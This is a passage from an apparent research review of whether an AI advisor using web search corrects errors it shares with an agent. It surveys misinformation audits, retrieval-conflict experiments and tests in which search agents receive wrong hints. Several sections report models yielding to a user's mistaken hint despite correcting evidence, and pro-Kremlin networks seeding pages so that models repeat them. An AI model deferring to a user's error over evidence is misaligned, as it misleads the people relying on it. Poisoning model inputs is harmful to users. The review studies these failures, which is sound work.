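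For the procedures, Wong and colleagues compared queries such as "why is hysterectomy dangerous" and "why is hysterectomy safe". They measured overlap by dividing the number of pages cited in both answers by the number cited in either. The average overlap was 0.16 for AI Overviews and 0.31 for Perplexity. If each answer cited ten pages, that would be about three and five pages in common. When both answers cited the same page, they drew on different parts of it. Neither query assumes anything false, so the comparison measures how much wording changes the evidence an answer uses, not how often it leads to an error.

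The study is limited because it covers only 13 diagnoses and GPT-4o labelled the answers, although the researchers checked a sample and settled doubtful cases. The products have also changed since. More recent audits nevertheless had similar results. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that six commercial chatbots were very fragile under imperfect prompts when answering questions about emerging news.

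*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of breast-cancer searches, found the largest effect of wording, though on TikTok rather than a web search engine. For people noticing a symptom and searching in the language of alternative medicine, 54 per cent of the relevant results contained possible misinformation, compared with 6 to 7 per cent with clinical vocabulary. But even a carefully worded search, "evidence-based breast cancer recovery", returned possible misinformation in 15 of 55 relevant results.

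Query wording could therefore lower r for an advisor that shares the agent's misconception. Audits can show that a query that assumes the misconception returns worse evidence, but only an experiment can show whether a wrong hint leads a model to write such a query.

An answer based on a search may be wrong even when the question is ordinary. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scores AI Overviews on health questions against marking schemes that physicians wrote. Some of these schemes deduct points for particular inaccurate or harmful statements. Where they did, about 22 per cent of Overviews made at least one such statement. The share ranged from 13 per cent for emergency referrals to 35 per cent for questions about how detailed an answer should be. The rate for health questions in general is probably lower, since physicians are more likely to write such a deduction where a mistake is likely.

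### Chatbots before and after live search

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, regularly tests the leading chatbots on ten false claims in the news. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) reports that NewsGuard's testers word each claim neutrally, in a leading way, and as someone who wants to spread it would. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025, a period in which chatbots adopted live search. The last two rows below are calculated from its figures.

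| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rejected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it, as a share of responses that gave an answer | 26% | 35% |

Both false answers and correct rejections increased because the chatbots stopped declining to answer. Among the responses that did answer, the share of false claims rose less than it did across all responses. The rate across all responses still matters for an advisor, because one that declines to answer at least doesn't confirm the agent's error. If an agent already believed one of these claims, the chatbots would have repeated its error 18 per cent of the time in 2024 and 35 per cent of the time in 2025.

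NewsGuard attributes the rise to chatbots drawing on a polluted web. This may be partly right, but the comparison can't establish it. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that developers had both given chatbots web access and made them decline fewer prompts. The models were also new, and the questions had changed because NewsGuard tests claims from current news. Perplexity doesn't fit NewsGuard's explanation well. It was already a search product in 2024, when it rejected every false claim, yet a year later it repeated 47 per cent of the false claims tested, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*.

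The rates also vary from month to month. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the share of responses that either repeated the false claim or gave no answer fell from 40 per cent in June to 25 per cent in July. It rose to 35 per cent in August. Each round tests only ten claims, so a few hard ones can change the result a lot. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a false-answer rate of just over 28 per cent for 11 chatbots, lower than in August 2025 but well above August 2024.

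Chatbots with access to the same web performed very differently. In August 2025, Claude repeated 10 per cent of the false claims, Gemini 17 per cent and ChatGPT 40 per cent. The results evidently depended a good deal on which pages the search returned and how the model treated them, so an average over ten products is a poor guide to any one advisor.

One claim from that month shows how live search could create a shared error. A Russian influence operation had invented a story that Igor Grosu, the leader of the Moldovan parliament, likened Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The Decoder reports that six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact. The six came from different companies, and because the story was in the news, they probably took it from the web rather than from training. An agent built on any of the six would have found five of the other nine chatbots repeating its error. NewsGuard singled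 this claim out, so it is hardly typical, but it shows that models from different developers can still make the same error when they search the same web.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in such findings. It sells data to AI companies, and in *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* it promotes two of its own data sets as a safeguard for language models. It also chooses the false claims, and a third of the prompts are attempts to obtain misinformation, so the results don't estimate how often ordinary questions get false answers. NewsGuard does say in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it has given researchers prompts on request so that they could check its findings.

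### Manipulation or missing information

NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33 per cent of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, offers a competing interpretation. Its researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned broad claims that the media had widely debunked, and five matched details from Pravda stories that were too obscure for anyone to have debunked. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in each of two cities, Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 responses.

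Only 21 responses, or 5 per cent, supported the false claim. Thirty-four cited a Pravda site, four of them to support the claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". Of the 34 responses, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the researchers' own obscure ones. None of the 96 responses on the three widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site.

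The researchers conclude that chatbots cite such sites when a search finds nothing better, and that deliberate manipulation of the models explains little. They also criticise the March report for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. Their own evidence is limited because they coded the answers but not the number of reliable pages available for each prompt, and inferred the voids from how narrow the prompts were. They also acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially, in which case both explanations are true.

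Riddle describes a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that also suggests voids are a cause. Questions about NATO or peace talks led to pro-Kremlin links far more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees. NATO is widely covered, so a scarcity of sources probably isn't the only cause.

The bad citations appeared on questions that few good pages covered. For correcting a shared error, that matters more than the dispute over whether someone planted the false pages. If the models hadn't already learned in training that the widely debunked claims were false, search would probably have corrected an agent that believed one.

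### Search pages and chatbots on the same claims

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a July 2026 test of chatbots and search engines on the same 15 false narratives, which Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions for each narrative, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). NewsGuard put these questions to six chatbots with web access, while NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

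*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that on 18 of the 120 first pages of search results (15 per cent), the only relevant results repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 responses (7 per cent), clearly rejected it in about three-quarters, and gave muddled answers in the rest. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and expressed doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

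The other 102 first pages set an upper limit on r for these queries. NPR counted a result as relevant even if it only gave background, so some of these pages may have contained no correction. Still, a search for a fairly recent and obscure falsehood often returned something better than the falsehood.

The chatbots may fail less often for several reasons. They can run more than one search and find corrections in other languages. They can also judge who made a claim and reject it without finding a correction. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. An advisor that reasons this way could correct the agent even in a data void.

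But search did not help every product. AI summaries at the top of the results failed more often than the ordinary links below them, and Bing's summaries failed on most of the questions for which they appeared. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. Bad pages may have misled it, but harder questions may also have worse sources. Google objected that the queries were rare and that many of the "failed" responses still gave useful context. The rarity of the queries matters less here, because the errors that the advisor and agent still share are probably on obscure questions.

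### Pages written by AI

Language models now write some of the pages that search engines return, so a search can return the same errors that the advisor and the agent share. A model writes a false claim in an article, a search engine indexes the article, and the advisor finds it when checking the same claim. The article looks like a second source but adds no independent evidence.

It is hard to say how often this happens. The Decoder cites a NewsGuard count of 966 AI-generated news sites in 16 languages, but many of these sites may rank too low for an advisor to see them, and not everything on them is false. To estimate the effect on r and h, we would need to know what share of the top results was written by models, how often those pages are wrong, and whether search engines rank them above pages written by people. Ranking them higher would increase the damage even if they were only a small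 part of the web.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) covers part of this loop in a simulated network. One model first writes an article supporting a false claim. Claude Sonnet 5 refused in 13 of 540 cases and Claude Opus 5 in 3, while the other eight models never refused. The experiment measures how often models later recommend something that doesn't exist.

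Working from the earlier evidence, the models recommended the nonexistent item in 15 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When they searched again, the range was 13 to 73 per cent. Every model improved, but none by more than about five percentage points. A second search therefore seems to correct few of these errors when false pages are among those it can return. The experimenters supplied the false articles, so the rates don't measure how common such pages are on the real web.

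Some people also publish false pages so that models will repeat them. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that pages from one network that does this are in Common Crawl, a public web archive. The same page could therefore reach a model through both training and search.

An advisor is more likely to catch a shared error if it looks for a source with first-hand access to the fact. For the missing flatmate, that would be the local police force's page. For many obscure facts no such page exists, and the advisor may be unable to tell whether the three articles it has found are independent or all rely on the same source.

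## Experiments with supplied passages: stored belief against evidence

An advisor that has a correct page in its input may still answer incorrectly because it keeps its stored belief. To test this step separately from search, researchers give the model a passage that contradicts its belief and record which answer it gives. These experiments provide estimates of u, the chance that an advisor adopts correcting evidence. They are also relevant to h, the chance that a search misleads it.

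### One question, five passages

In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a question without any documents and record its answer. They then repeat the question with a passage that contradicts this answer in the model's input. Finally, they count how often the model keeps its first answer, adopts the passage's answer or gives a third one.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, ran this experiment on six models of that time. Their 1,294 questions covered drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. They drew each question from a real page and made copies of the relevant passage with the answer changed to something between slightly wrong and absurd. One question was about the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference page gave 30 mg, but OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it didn't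 have the page.

| Dose in the passage | GPT-4o's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg | Kept its error |
| 12 mg | 20 mg | Kept its error |
| 30 mg (true) | 30 mg | Corrected its error |
| 45 mg | 45 mg | Adopted a new error |
| 300 mg | 20 mg | Kept its error |

If an agent's stored belief were also 20 mg, GPT-4o as its advisor would repeat the error in three of the five cases. GPT-4o's answer of 45 mg would be worse advice, but it would at least disagree with the agent.

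A model that accepts what every passage says is as easy to mislead with false passages as it is to correct with accurate ones, so a high adoption rate is neither good nor bad in itself.

### Models that cling to stored answers

*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) uses the term "prior dominance" for a model's tendency to override a passage with its stored belief. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents. The study replaced the true answer in each passage with a made-up name and tested four models on 1,000 questions from each of three question sets. Although the models were instructed to answer strictly from the text, GPT-4o-mini overrode the passage in 47 per cent of cases, and three Qwen models did so in 33 to 43 per cent.

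These rates may be too high, because Or counted an override whenever the model still gave the original answer an average per-token probability above 5 per cent. A model can do that while writing the passage's answer. Keeping the original answer was also factually correct, because the passages were false. As Or acknowledges, the larger models may have recognised the made-up names as fakes.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, used a stricter definition of belief and found that models sometimes stuck to their stored beliefs when a passage contradicted them. They counted an answer as a stored belief only if the model gave it consistently across several rewordings of the question and rejected the alternative. They then told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and five smaller models to answer only from the passage. Every model did worse when the passage contradicted its belief. GPT-5.2 scored about 31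 percentage points lower with implausible contradicting passages than with passages that agreed with its belief.

### Models that abandon correct answers

By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that when the model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, Claude Opus adopted the wrong answer 31 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 61 per cent and GPT-3.5 63 per cent.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer models, which adopted the false answer even more often. Each of its 450 questions, mostly about creative works, came after a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 98 per cent of the time. The models would have got some of these questions wrong anyway, but Claude and GPT-5.5 still adopted the false answer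 99 per cent of the time on the third of the question set with the best-known subjects.

A supplied passage can change a model's answer even when the model has been told to disregard it. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89 per cent if the passage agreed with its stored belief and 34 per cent if a plausible passage contradicted that belief.

Documents that nobody has falsified can do much more good than harm. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 1,186 chemistry questions, many of which require facts from several documents. Average accuracy rose from 37 per cent without documents to 81 per cent when the models ran their own searches in a fixed collection of texts. This is a net gain, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the models lost. But it suggests that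 an advisor's h depends heavily on how often the search returns false pages.

### What tips the balance

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers make the passages. Jeripity Venkata contrasts two influential earlier studies. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models ignored the passage about 47 per cent of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models adopted its answer about 96 per cent of the time. Longpre and colleagues had swapped one name in an existing text, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original answer. Xie and colleagues used passages that were fluent and consistent throughout. The explanation is reasonable, but Jeripity Venkata did not give the same models both kinds of passage to test it.

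Plausibility matters in other experiments too. In the olanzapine example, GPT-4o adopted 45 mg but not 300 mg. Across their data, Wu and colleagues found that the further a passage's answer was from the model's own, the less often the model adopted it. When Sun and colleagues replaced the plausible contradicting passages with implausible ones, GPT-5.2's accuracy from its own knowledge recovered from 34 to 72 per cent. This tendency protects a model against absurd pages, but it could also hinder correction, since a model whose stored belief is far from the true answer may reject that answer as implausible.

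Wu and colleagues also found that models adopted the passage more readily when they had assigned a low probability to their first answer. Jeripity Venkata studied the same question using the popularity of a fact's subject, measured by Wikipedia page views, as a rough guide to how often a model had seen the fact in training. With a single passage, popularity made almost no difference, except for Llama 4 Maverick. It mattered much more when the model had answered in an earlier turn and then saw a new source that disagreed. There, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer on 95 per cent of the most obscure questions and 71 per cent of the best-known ones. For Llama, the rates were 85 and 54 per cent. Gemini's rate hardly changed with popularity.

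An advisor that sees its own earlier advice, as OpenRouter's does, can end up in the same position. If it has already told the agent to wait 24 hours, it may be less likely to accept a police page that contradicts this, particularly because the 24-hour rule is so well known.

It is less clear whether it matters how consistently the training text states a fact. According to Jeripity Venkata, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) found that how often editors changed an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, predicted resistance to a passage better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but tested mostly stable facts and counted every edit to the subject's entry, not only edits to the fact in question. Consistency could matter for misconceptions, because the training text is inconsistent about a myth that many pages repeat and many others correct.

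The wording of the task had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to answer only from the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Under the first instruction, all five models adopted the false answer every time. Under the second, the rate fell to 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for Claude and 12 per cent for Gemini, but only to 51 per cent for Llama and 71 per cent for DeepSeek V3.

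GPT-5.5 resisted surprisingly well, given how badly GPT-5.2 did under a similar instruction from Sun and colleagues. The newer model may be better at this, but the experiments also differed. Jeripity Venkata's instruction warned of errors, and the document was a single sentence. Sun and colleagues used longer passages and chose questions with more than one acceptable answer, so their passages were probably more convincing.

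A developer who tells an advisor to distrust web pages will probably make it harder to mislead, but may also make it harder to correct. Jeripity Venkata's experiment could not detect the second effect because all its passages were false.

An advisor's task is often closer to grading than to answering, because the advisor compares the agent's plan with the evidence. Sun and colleagues found that stored beliefs also affect grading. In one case, the question was whether people could treat toothache at home, and the supplied passage said they could, recommending motor oil among other things. The reference answer was yes, and the answer being graded also said yes and repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o still marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, its agreement with a human grader was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between two humans. GPT-4o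 was right that the advice was dangerous, but a false belief could make an advisor reject a correct plan in the same way.

### Most tests run in the wrong direction

Many of these experiments give a model a false passage that contradicts a stored belief that is often true. Correcting a shared misconception requires a true passage to override a false belief, and we can't assume that models follow the passage equally often in both cases.

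Two studies, *ClashEval* and *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), measured both. The second tested six models in ten languages, using 898 factual questions about particular people, places and works, and 1,000 yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning.

| | Adopted a true passage over a false belief | Kept a true belief against a false passage |
|---|---|---|
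| Wu and colleagues, range over six models | 79–90% | 21–59% |
| Zhao and colleagues, factual questions, average | 81% | 13% |
| Zhao and colleagues, reasoning questions, average | 85% | 28% |

True passages corrected most false beliefs, which is encouraging for an advisor that searches, but this is partly because the models adopted most passages, true or false. Or's results with unaltered passages also suggest that correction usually works. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 62 to 90 per cent, so the passages must have fixed at least 74 per cent of its errors, although this figure relies on the same lenient scoring as before.

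None of these studies selected popular misconceptions. A typical error in *ClashEval* is GPT-4o's answer that Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee in 1975, when the correct year was 1976. This looks like a near miss on an obscure fact, not an error the model learned from thousands of web pages. The results are close to the value of 0.9 for u that we assumed earlier for an obscure fact, but the 0.6 for a popular misconception is still a guess.

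Jeripity Venkata's data suggest that a strong misconception could be harder to correct than these averages imply. When the prompt quoted the model's earlier answer, Llama adopted the passage on 83 per cent of the questions it had originally got wrong, but on only 57 per cent of those it had got right. The gap was small for the other four models. Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that models tend to be right about well-known facts, and well-known facts resist contradiction. A popular misconception is a wrong answer that the model has seen many times, so it may resist correction as strongly as a well-known truth does.

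A further reason for caution is that Zhao and colleagues told the models to answer from the supplied text, which favours adoption. An advisor asked to check a plan gets no such instruction unless the developer adds it. They also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might help or hurt when a passage contradicts a stored belief, but clearly helps models combine several true passages. With all the necessary documents supplied, GPT-4o correctly answered 56 per cent of the chemistry questions in the study by Astaraki and colleagues, and 78 per cent when told to reason step by step. Failure to use good evidence therefore doesn't always mean that a stored belief overrode it.

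### Real documents and the "parametric bias"

The most detailed test of true passages against false beliefs is by Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They asked models questions from six public data sets without documents and kept only those on which the model's answer was wrong and contradicted the document. This left between about 1,200 and 7,000 questions, depending on the model and data set. They then supplied the original passage. In one example, the model had answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, while the passage correctly gives cholera.

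Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B gave the correct answer 77 per cent of the time, on average, once they had the passage. They repeated their original error in about 2 per cent of cases and gave a different wrong answer in most of the rest. Across the three main models and all data sets, the share of repeated errors ranged from 0.1 to 6.2 per cent. Such a low rate is good for an advisor, since even a different wrong answer would differ from the answer of an agent that shared the original error.

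The true share of repeated errors is probably higher. An answer counted as repeated only if it matched the first one exactly, so a model that changed "24 hours" to "a full day" would have counted as giving a new wrong answer. The only prompt printed in the paper's main text also includes an instruction to extract the answer directly from the passage. And every passage contained the correct answer, which web search results may not.

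In many of the remaining failures, the model's wrong answer also appeared in the passage. One question asked who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, but the model kept its original answer, Beyoncé. In the failed cases for Llama2-7B, the wrong answer appeared in 32 to 88 per cent of the passages, depending on the data set, compared with 5 to 28 per cent of all passages. Models were 1 to 11 percentage points more likely to repeat their wrong answer when it was in the passage, depending on the model and data set, an effect Kortukov and colleagues call parametric bias.

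This comparison alone can't show that the wrong answer's presence caused the failure, because a passage that names two performers is also harder to read than one that names only Coldplay. Kortukov and colleagues therefore masked the wrong answer in the passages. Models then repeated it less often, by up to 1.8 points, but accuracy generally fell slightly, so masking mostly replaced one wrong answer with another.

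Adding the wrong answer had a much larger effect. When it appeared after the passage, behind the words "Unrelated text", Llama2-7B's average rate of repeating its error rose from 1.6 to 9.5 per cent, and Mixtral's rose from 2.2 to about 7.4 per cent. The added words gave no reason to prefer the old answer, so its presence alone seems to have been enough to raise these rates.

### Pages that debunk a myth

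This effect could be a problem for debunking pages, because they usually restate the myth. A police page that says "You do not have to wait 24 hours" contains the advisor's wrong answer. If parametric bias carries over, that page would correct the advisor less reliably than one that says "Report a missing person immediately", which doesn't mention a wait.

This is an inference from Kortukov and colleagues' results, not something they tested. In their passages, the wrong answer usually appears in some other role, as Beyoncé does, whereas a debunking page explicitly denies it. The denial might cancel the effect or even help the model correct its answer, since it identifies the false belief. The models were also small and old by current standards, and Kortukov and colleagues report signs that larger models have less of this bias. A direct test would ask a model questions on which it holds a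 misconception and supply two versions of the same page, one that mentions the misconception and one that doesn't.

Even if the inference is right, debunking pages would be useful. In the earlier misconception example with good sources and an advisor that always searches, lowering u by 11 points (the largest effect in the data) would raise the chance that the advisor repeats the agent's error only from 0.39 to about 0.43.

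### When the passages disagree

A real search often returns pages that contradict each other. The model's stored belief can then influence which pages it relies on.

Zhao and colleagues gave models a true passage in one language and a false passage in another. When factual questions were in the language of the true passage, models chose the right answer 66 to 80 per cent of the time if their stored belief was right in both languages, and 50 to 66 per cent if it was wrong in both. The language of the question mattered more than the stored belief. When it matched the false passage, models chose the right answer only 29 to 51 per cent of the time if their belief was right in both languages, and 10 to 27 per cent if it was wrong in both.

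Some of this gap may arise because models tend to know the easier facts. To separate that effect from the effect of stored belief, we can look at facts that a model knew in only one of the languages. When the question was in the language of the true passage, models did 2 to 15 points better if they knew the fact in that language than if they knew it in the other. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a wrong belief can suppress correct evidence. We should treat the exact figures with some caution, because one table caption in their paper defines these groups differently from the text, in a way that doesn't fit an experiment with one true and one false passage.

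Repetition also sways models. Sun and colleagues gave models a passage that contradicted the models' beliefs, either with an added explanation of the contradiction or repeated to the same length. When the task was to follow the passage, repeating it worked about as well as explaining the contradiction, or better. In the remaining errors, models favoured whichever answer appeared more often. Like the repeated rumour in Goldman's argument, a repeated passage contains no new evidence. Being swayed by it is a serious weakness in an advisor facing a misconception, because the false version often appears on more pages.

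Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, found a similar weakness with more realistic sets of documents. Their 500 questions came with about five or six passages each on average, including real search results that supported a valid answer and, for many questions, passages with a false answer or irrelevant text. The best standard method they tested with Llama 3.3 70B scored only 32.6 per cent. The number of passages supporting each answer varied, and performance fell as the support became more uneven. Many questions had several valid answers and the model had to give them all, so the score doesn't directly measure how well models resist misinformation. Results improved when separate copies of the model read one passage each before comparing answers, which stops a claim from being chosen just because more passages repeat it.

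Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models real web pages that disagreed on controversial questions. The models' answers depended heavily on how closely a page matched the query, and little on features that people care about, such as scientific references. A query that assumes a misconception could therefore bring up more pages that share it, and the model may give those pages more weight because they match the query better.

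Newer work suggests that models do consider where information comes from. According to *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models preferred information with a named source to information without one. When sources conflicted, they generally favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also preferred more popular sources to less popular ones of the same kind.

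This preference would help with the missing flatmate, where a police force's page contradicts blogs and forum posts. It can only help if the advisor can see where each passage comes from, so a search tool should return the site's name with the text. The preference would do harm where the official source is wrong, as some news and government pages were in the searches Tonneau and colleagues examined.

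## Experiments in which the model searches after a wrong answer

When the agent and the advisor share an error, the advisor starts its search with a wrong answer already in its input, its stored beliefs or both. That wrong answer can affect every step from the first query to the final answer. The experiments with supplied passages skipped most of these steps because the researchers chose the evidence. In the experiments below, researchers put a wrong answer in the conversation and then mostly let the model search for itself. The model is in much the same position as an advisor, except that the wrong answer comes from a user or the model's own earlier turn rather than from a separate agent.

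### A user who is wrong and asks for a check

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built 200 small fictional worlds for this test. Each world has 19 to 29 documents, each typically 17 or 18 words long. In one world, the question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time correctly name Dagny Vantiel, three later records name Maren Corvane, and the other documents are irrelevant. Xiao and Yu invented all the names, so no model could know the answer from training.

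The models could make up to eight tool calls, each to run a keyword search or open a document. A search returned up to three results, each with a title and a short extract. In one condition, the models received only the question. In another, the user added a wrong hint: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

The wrong hint is very mild, since the user admits doubt and asks for a check. The table shows its effect on nine models. Each of the last three columns gives the figure without the hint first, then the figure with it.

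| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Correcting document appeared in results | Model opened it | Gave the hinted answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
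| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% → 0% |

Xiao and Yu also ran a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, but excluded it here because it often returned empty responses, more often without the hint than with it. In the six models that lost accuracy, the hint mostly led to wrong answers rather than refusals to choose, which rose by less than five points in each model.

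The models failed at different stages. Luna and Sol, both from OpenAI, failed when writing the search query. The hint raised the share of queries containing the wrong author's name from 14 to 79 per cent for Luna and from 15 to 68 per cent for Sol. These queries mostly returned documents that supported the wrong author. For Luna, r (the chance that a search brings in correcting evidence) fell from about 0.76 to 0.21. In the rare cases where Luna still found a correcting document, it always opened the document and seldom gave the hinted answer afterwards.

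Qwen3-Next failed mainly because it didn't open the correcting documents. It found them nearly as often as it did without the hint, but when one appeared in its results, it opened the document only 39 per cent of the time, down from 77 per cent. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku failed mostly after opening the documents. They saw the correct evidence about as often as they did without the hint, but still gave the user's answer. A better search engine might help Luna but would do little for GLM-5.

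### Echoed hints and the ranking of pages

The size of the effect on Luna and Sol may be partly due to the search tool, which ranks documents by matching words. A query that contains "Maren Corvane" brings up documents about Maren Corvane, and the documents on each side use deliberately different vocabulary. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't distinguish a preference for confirming evidence from a tendency to copy the user's words into the query.

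On the real web, a search for "24 hours missing person police" will probably return several pages explaining that no such rule exists, because pages that debunk a myth usually repeat it. The fictional worlds therefore probably understate how well search corrects well-known myths. They better represent obscure errors that nobody has debunked, such as the wrong opening year for a museum, where the correct page just gives a different year.

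Search tools that match on meaning also do worse when the query contains a misconception. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,610 ordinary questions. Some rewrites presuppose a wrong name ("In Michelangelo's portrait that we call the Mona Lisa, who did the painting?"). Others make a false claim about the topic ("Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?"), and the rest add an unrelated sentence. A small model, Qwen-3-8B, then answered from the passages that each search method ranked highest.

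| Ranking method | Accuracy, original questions | Accuracy, rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words) | 32.4% | 28.0% |
| Contriever (matches meaning) | 45.8% | 39.5% |
| Cross-encoder (reads query and passage together) | 46.1% | 40.9% |
| Liu and colleagues' ranker | 53.9% | 52.6% |

The first three methods lost four to six points. Not all of this loss comes from ranking, because the answering model also read the rewritten question and may have accepted its premise.

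Correct passages were often available but ranked too low, a problem Liu and colleagues call the "Buried Truth". For about three-quarters of the rewritten questions, at least one of Contriever's top 100 passages contained the correct answer. The cross-encoder ranked such a passage first for only 36.5 per cent of these questions, and in the top five for 66.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues trained their own ranker on examples of which passages let a model answer correctly despite a biased question, and it reached 48.3 and 77.8 per cent. Drawing on 100 candidate passages instead of 10 raised its accuracy by 8.7 points but didn't improve the cross-encoder's. All these rankings use rewritten questions, so they don't measure how far the misconception itself pushed the correct passages down.

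Their results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, are more relevant to shared errors because the misconception may come from the model itself rather than from the question. Accuracy rose from 35.5 per cent with the cross-encoder to 47.0 per cent with the new ranker, but the model still got more than half the questions wrong. The model was small and dates from 2025, so the results probably overstate the difficulty for a current advisor.

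A slanted query can still lead to the same conclusion. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a fact-checking system in which Llama 3.1 writes an imaginary article about a claim, which then serves as the search text. They asked for articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave both sides. Of all the documents retrieved using supporting or refuting articles, only 42 per cent were retrieved using both, yet the final verdicts on 500 claims stayed largely the same. The system initially retrieved 5,000 documents per claim, so even a slanted search may have left it with enough good evidence. A slanted search could much more easily leave an advisor that reads five results without that evidence.

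### A model's own wrong answer

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested models on their own errors, using real documents. The questions come from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 difficult questions that require several facts, with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators have marked the documents that contain the evidence and the answer. Each model first answered without documents. The researchers then put one of its wrong answers back into the conversation as a hint and let it search.

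In the main search runs, the smaller open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Nemotron each attempted 100 questions. They could take up to 20 rounds, and each search returned five results with previews. The retriever matched on meaning, whereas the fictional worlds used keyword search.

| | No hint | Wrong hint | Correct hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, correct answers | 29% | 26% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5, gave the wrong answer used as the hint | 2% | 10% | 2% |
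| Qwen3.5, average share of answer pages found | 50% | 51% | 58% |
| Nemotron, correct answers | 13% | 19% | 34% |
| Nemotron, gave the wrong answer used as the hint | 3% | 21% | 1% |
| Nemotron, average share of answer pages found | 25% | 31% | 35% |

If we treat the wrong hint as the agent's answer, J is the rate at which the model repeats it. Seeing the hint raised J from 2 to 10 per cent for Qwen3.5 and from 3 to 21 per cent for Nemotron. Accuracy hardly fell for one model and rose for the other, though the rise may be noise, since Qwen3.5's accuracy moved by four points when the researchers repeated a run. Both models got most of these questions wrong even without the hint, and the hint turned some of their independent mistakes into copies of the agent's.

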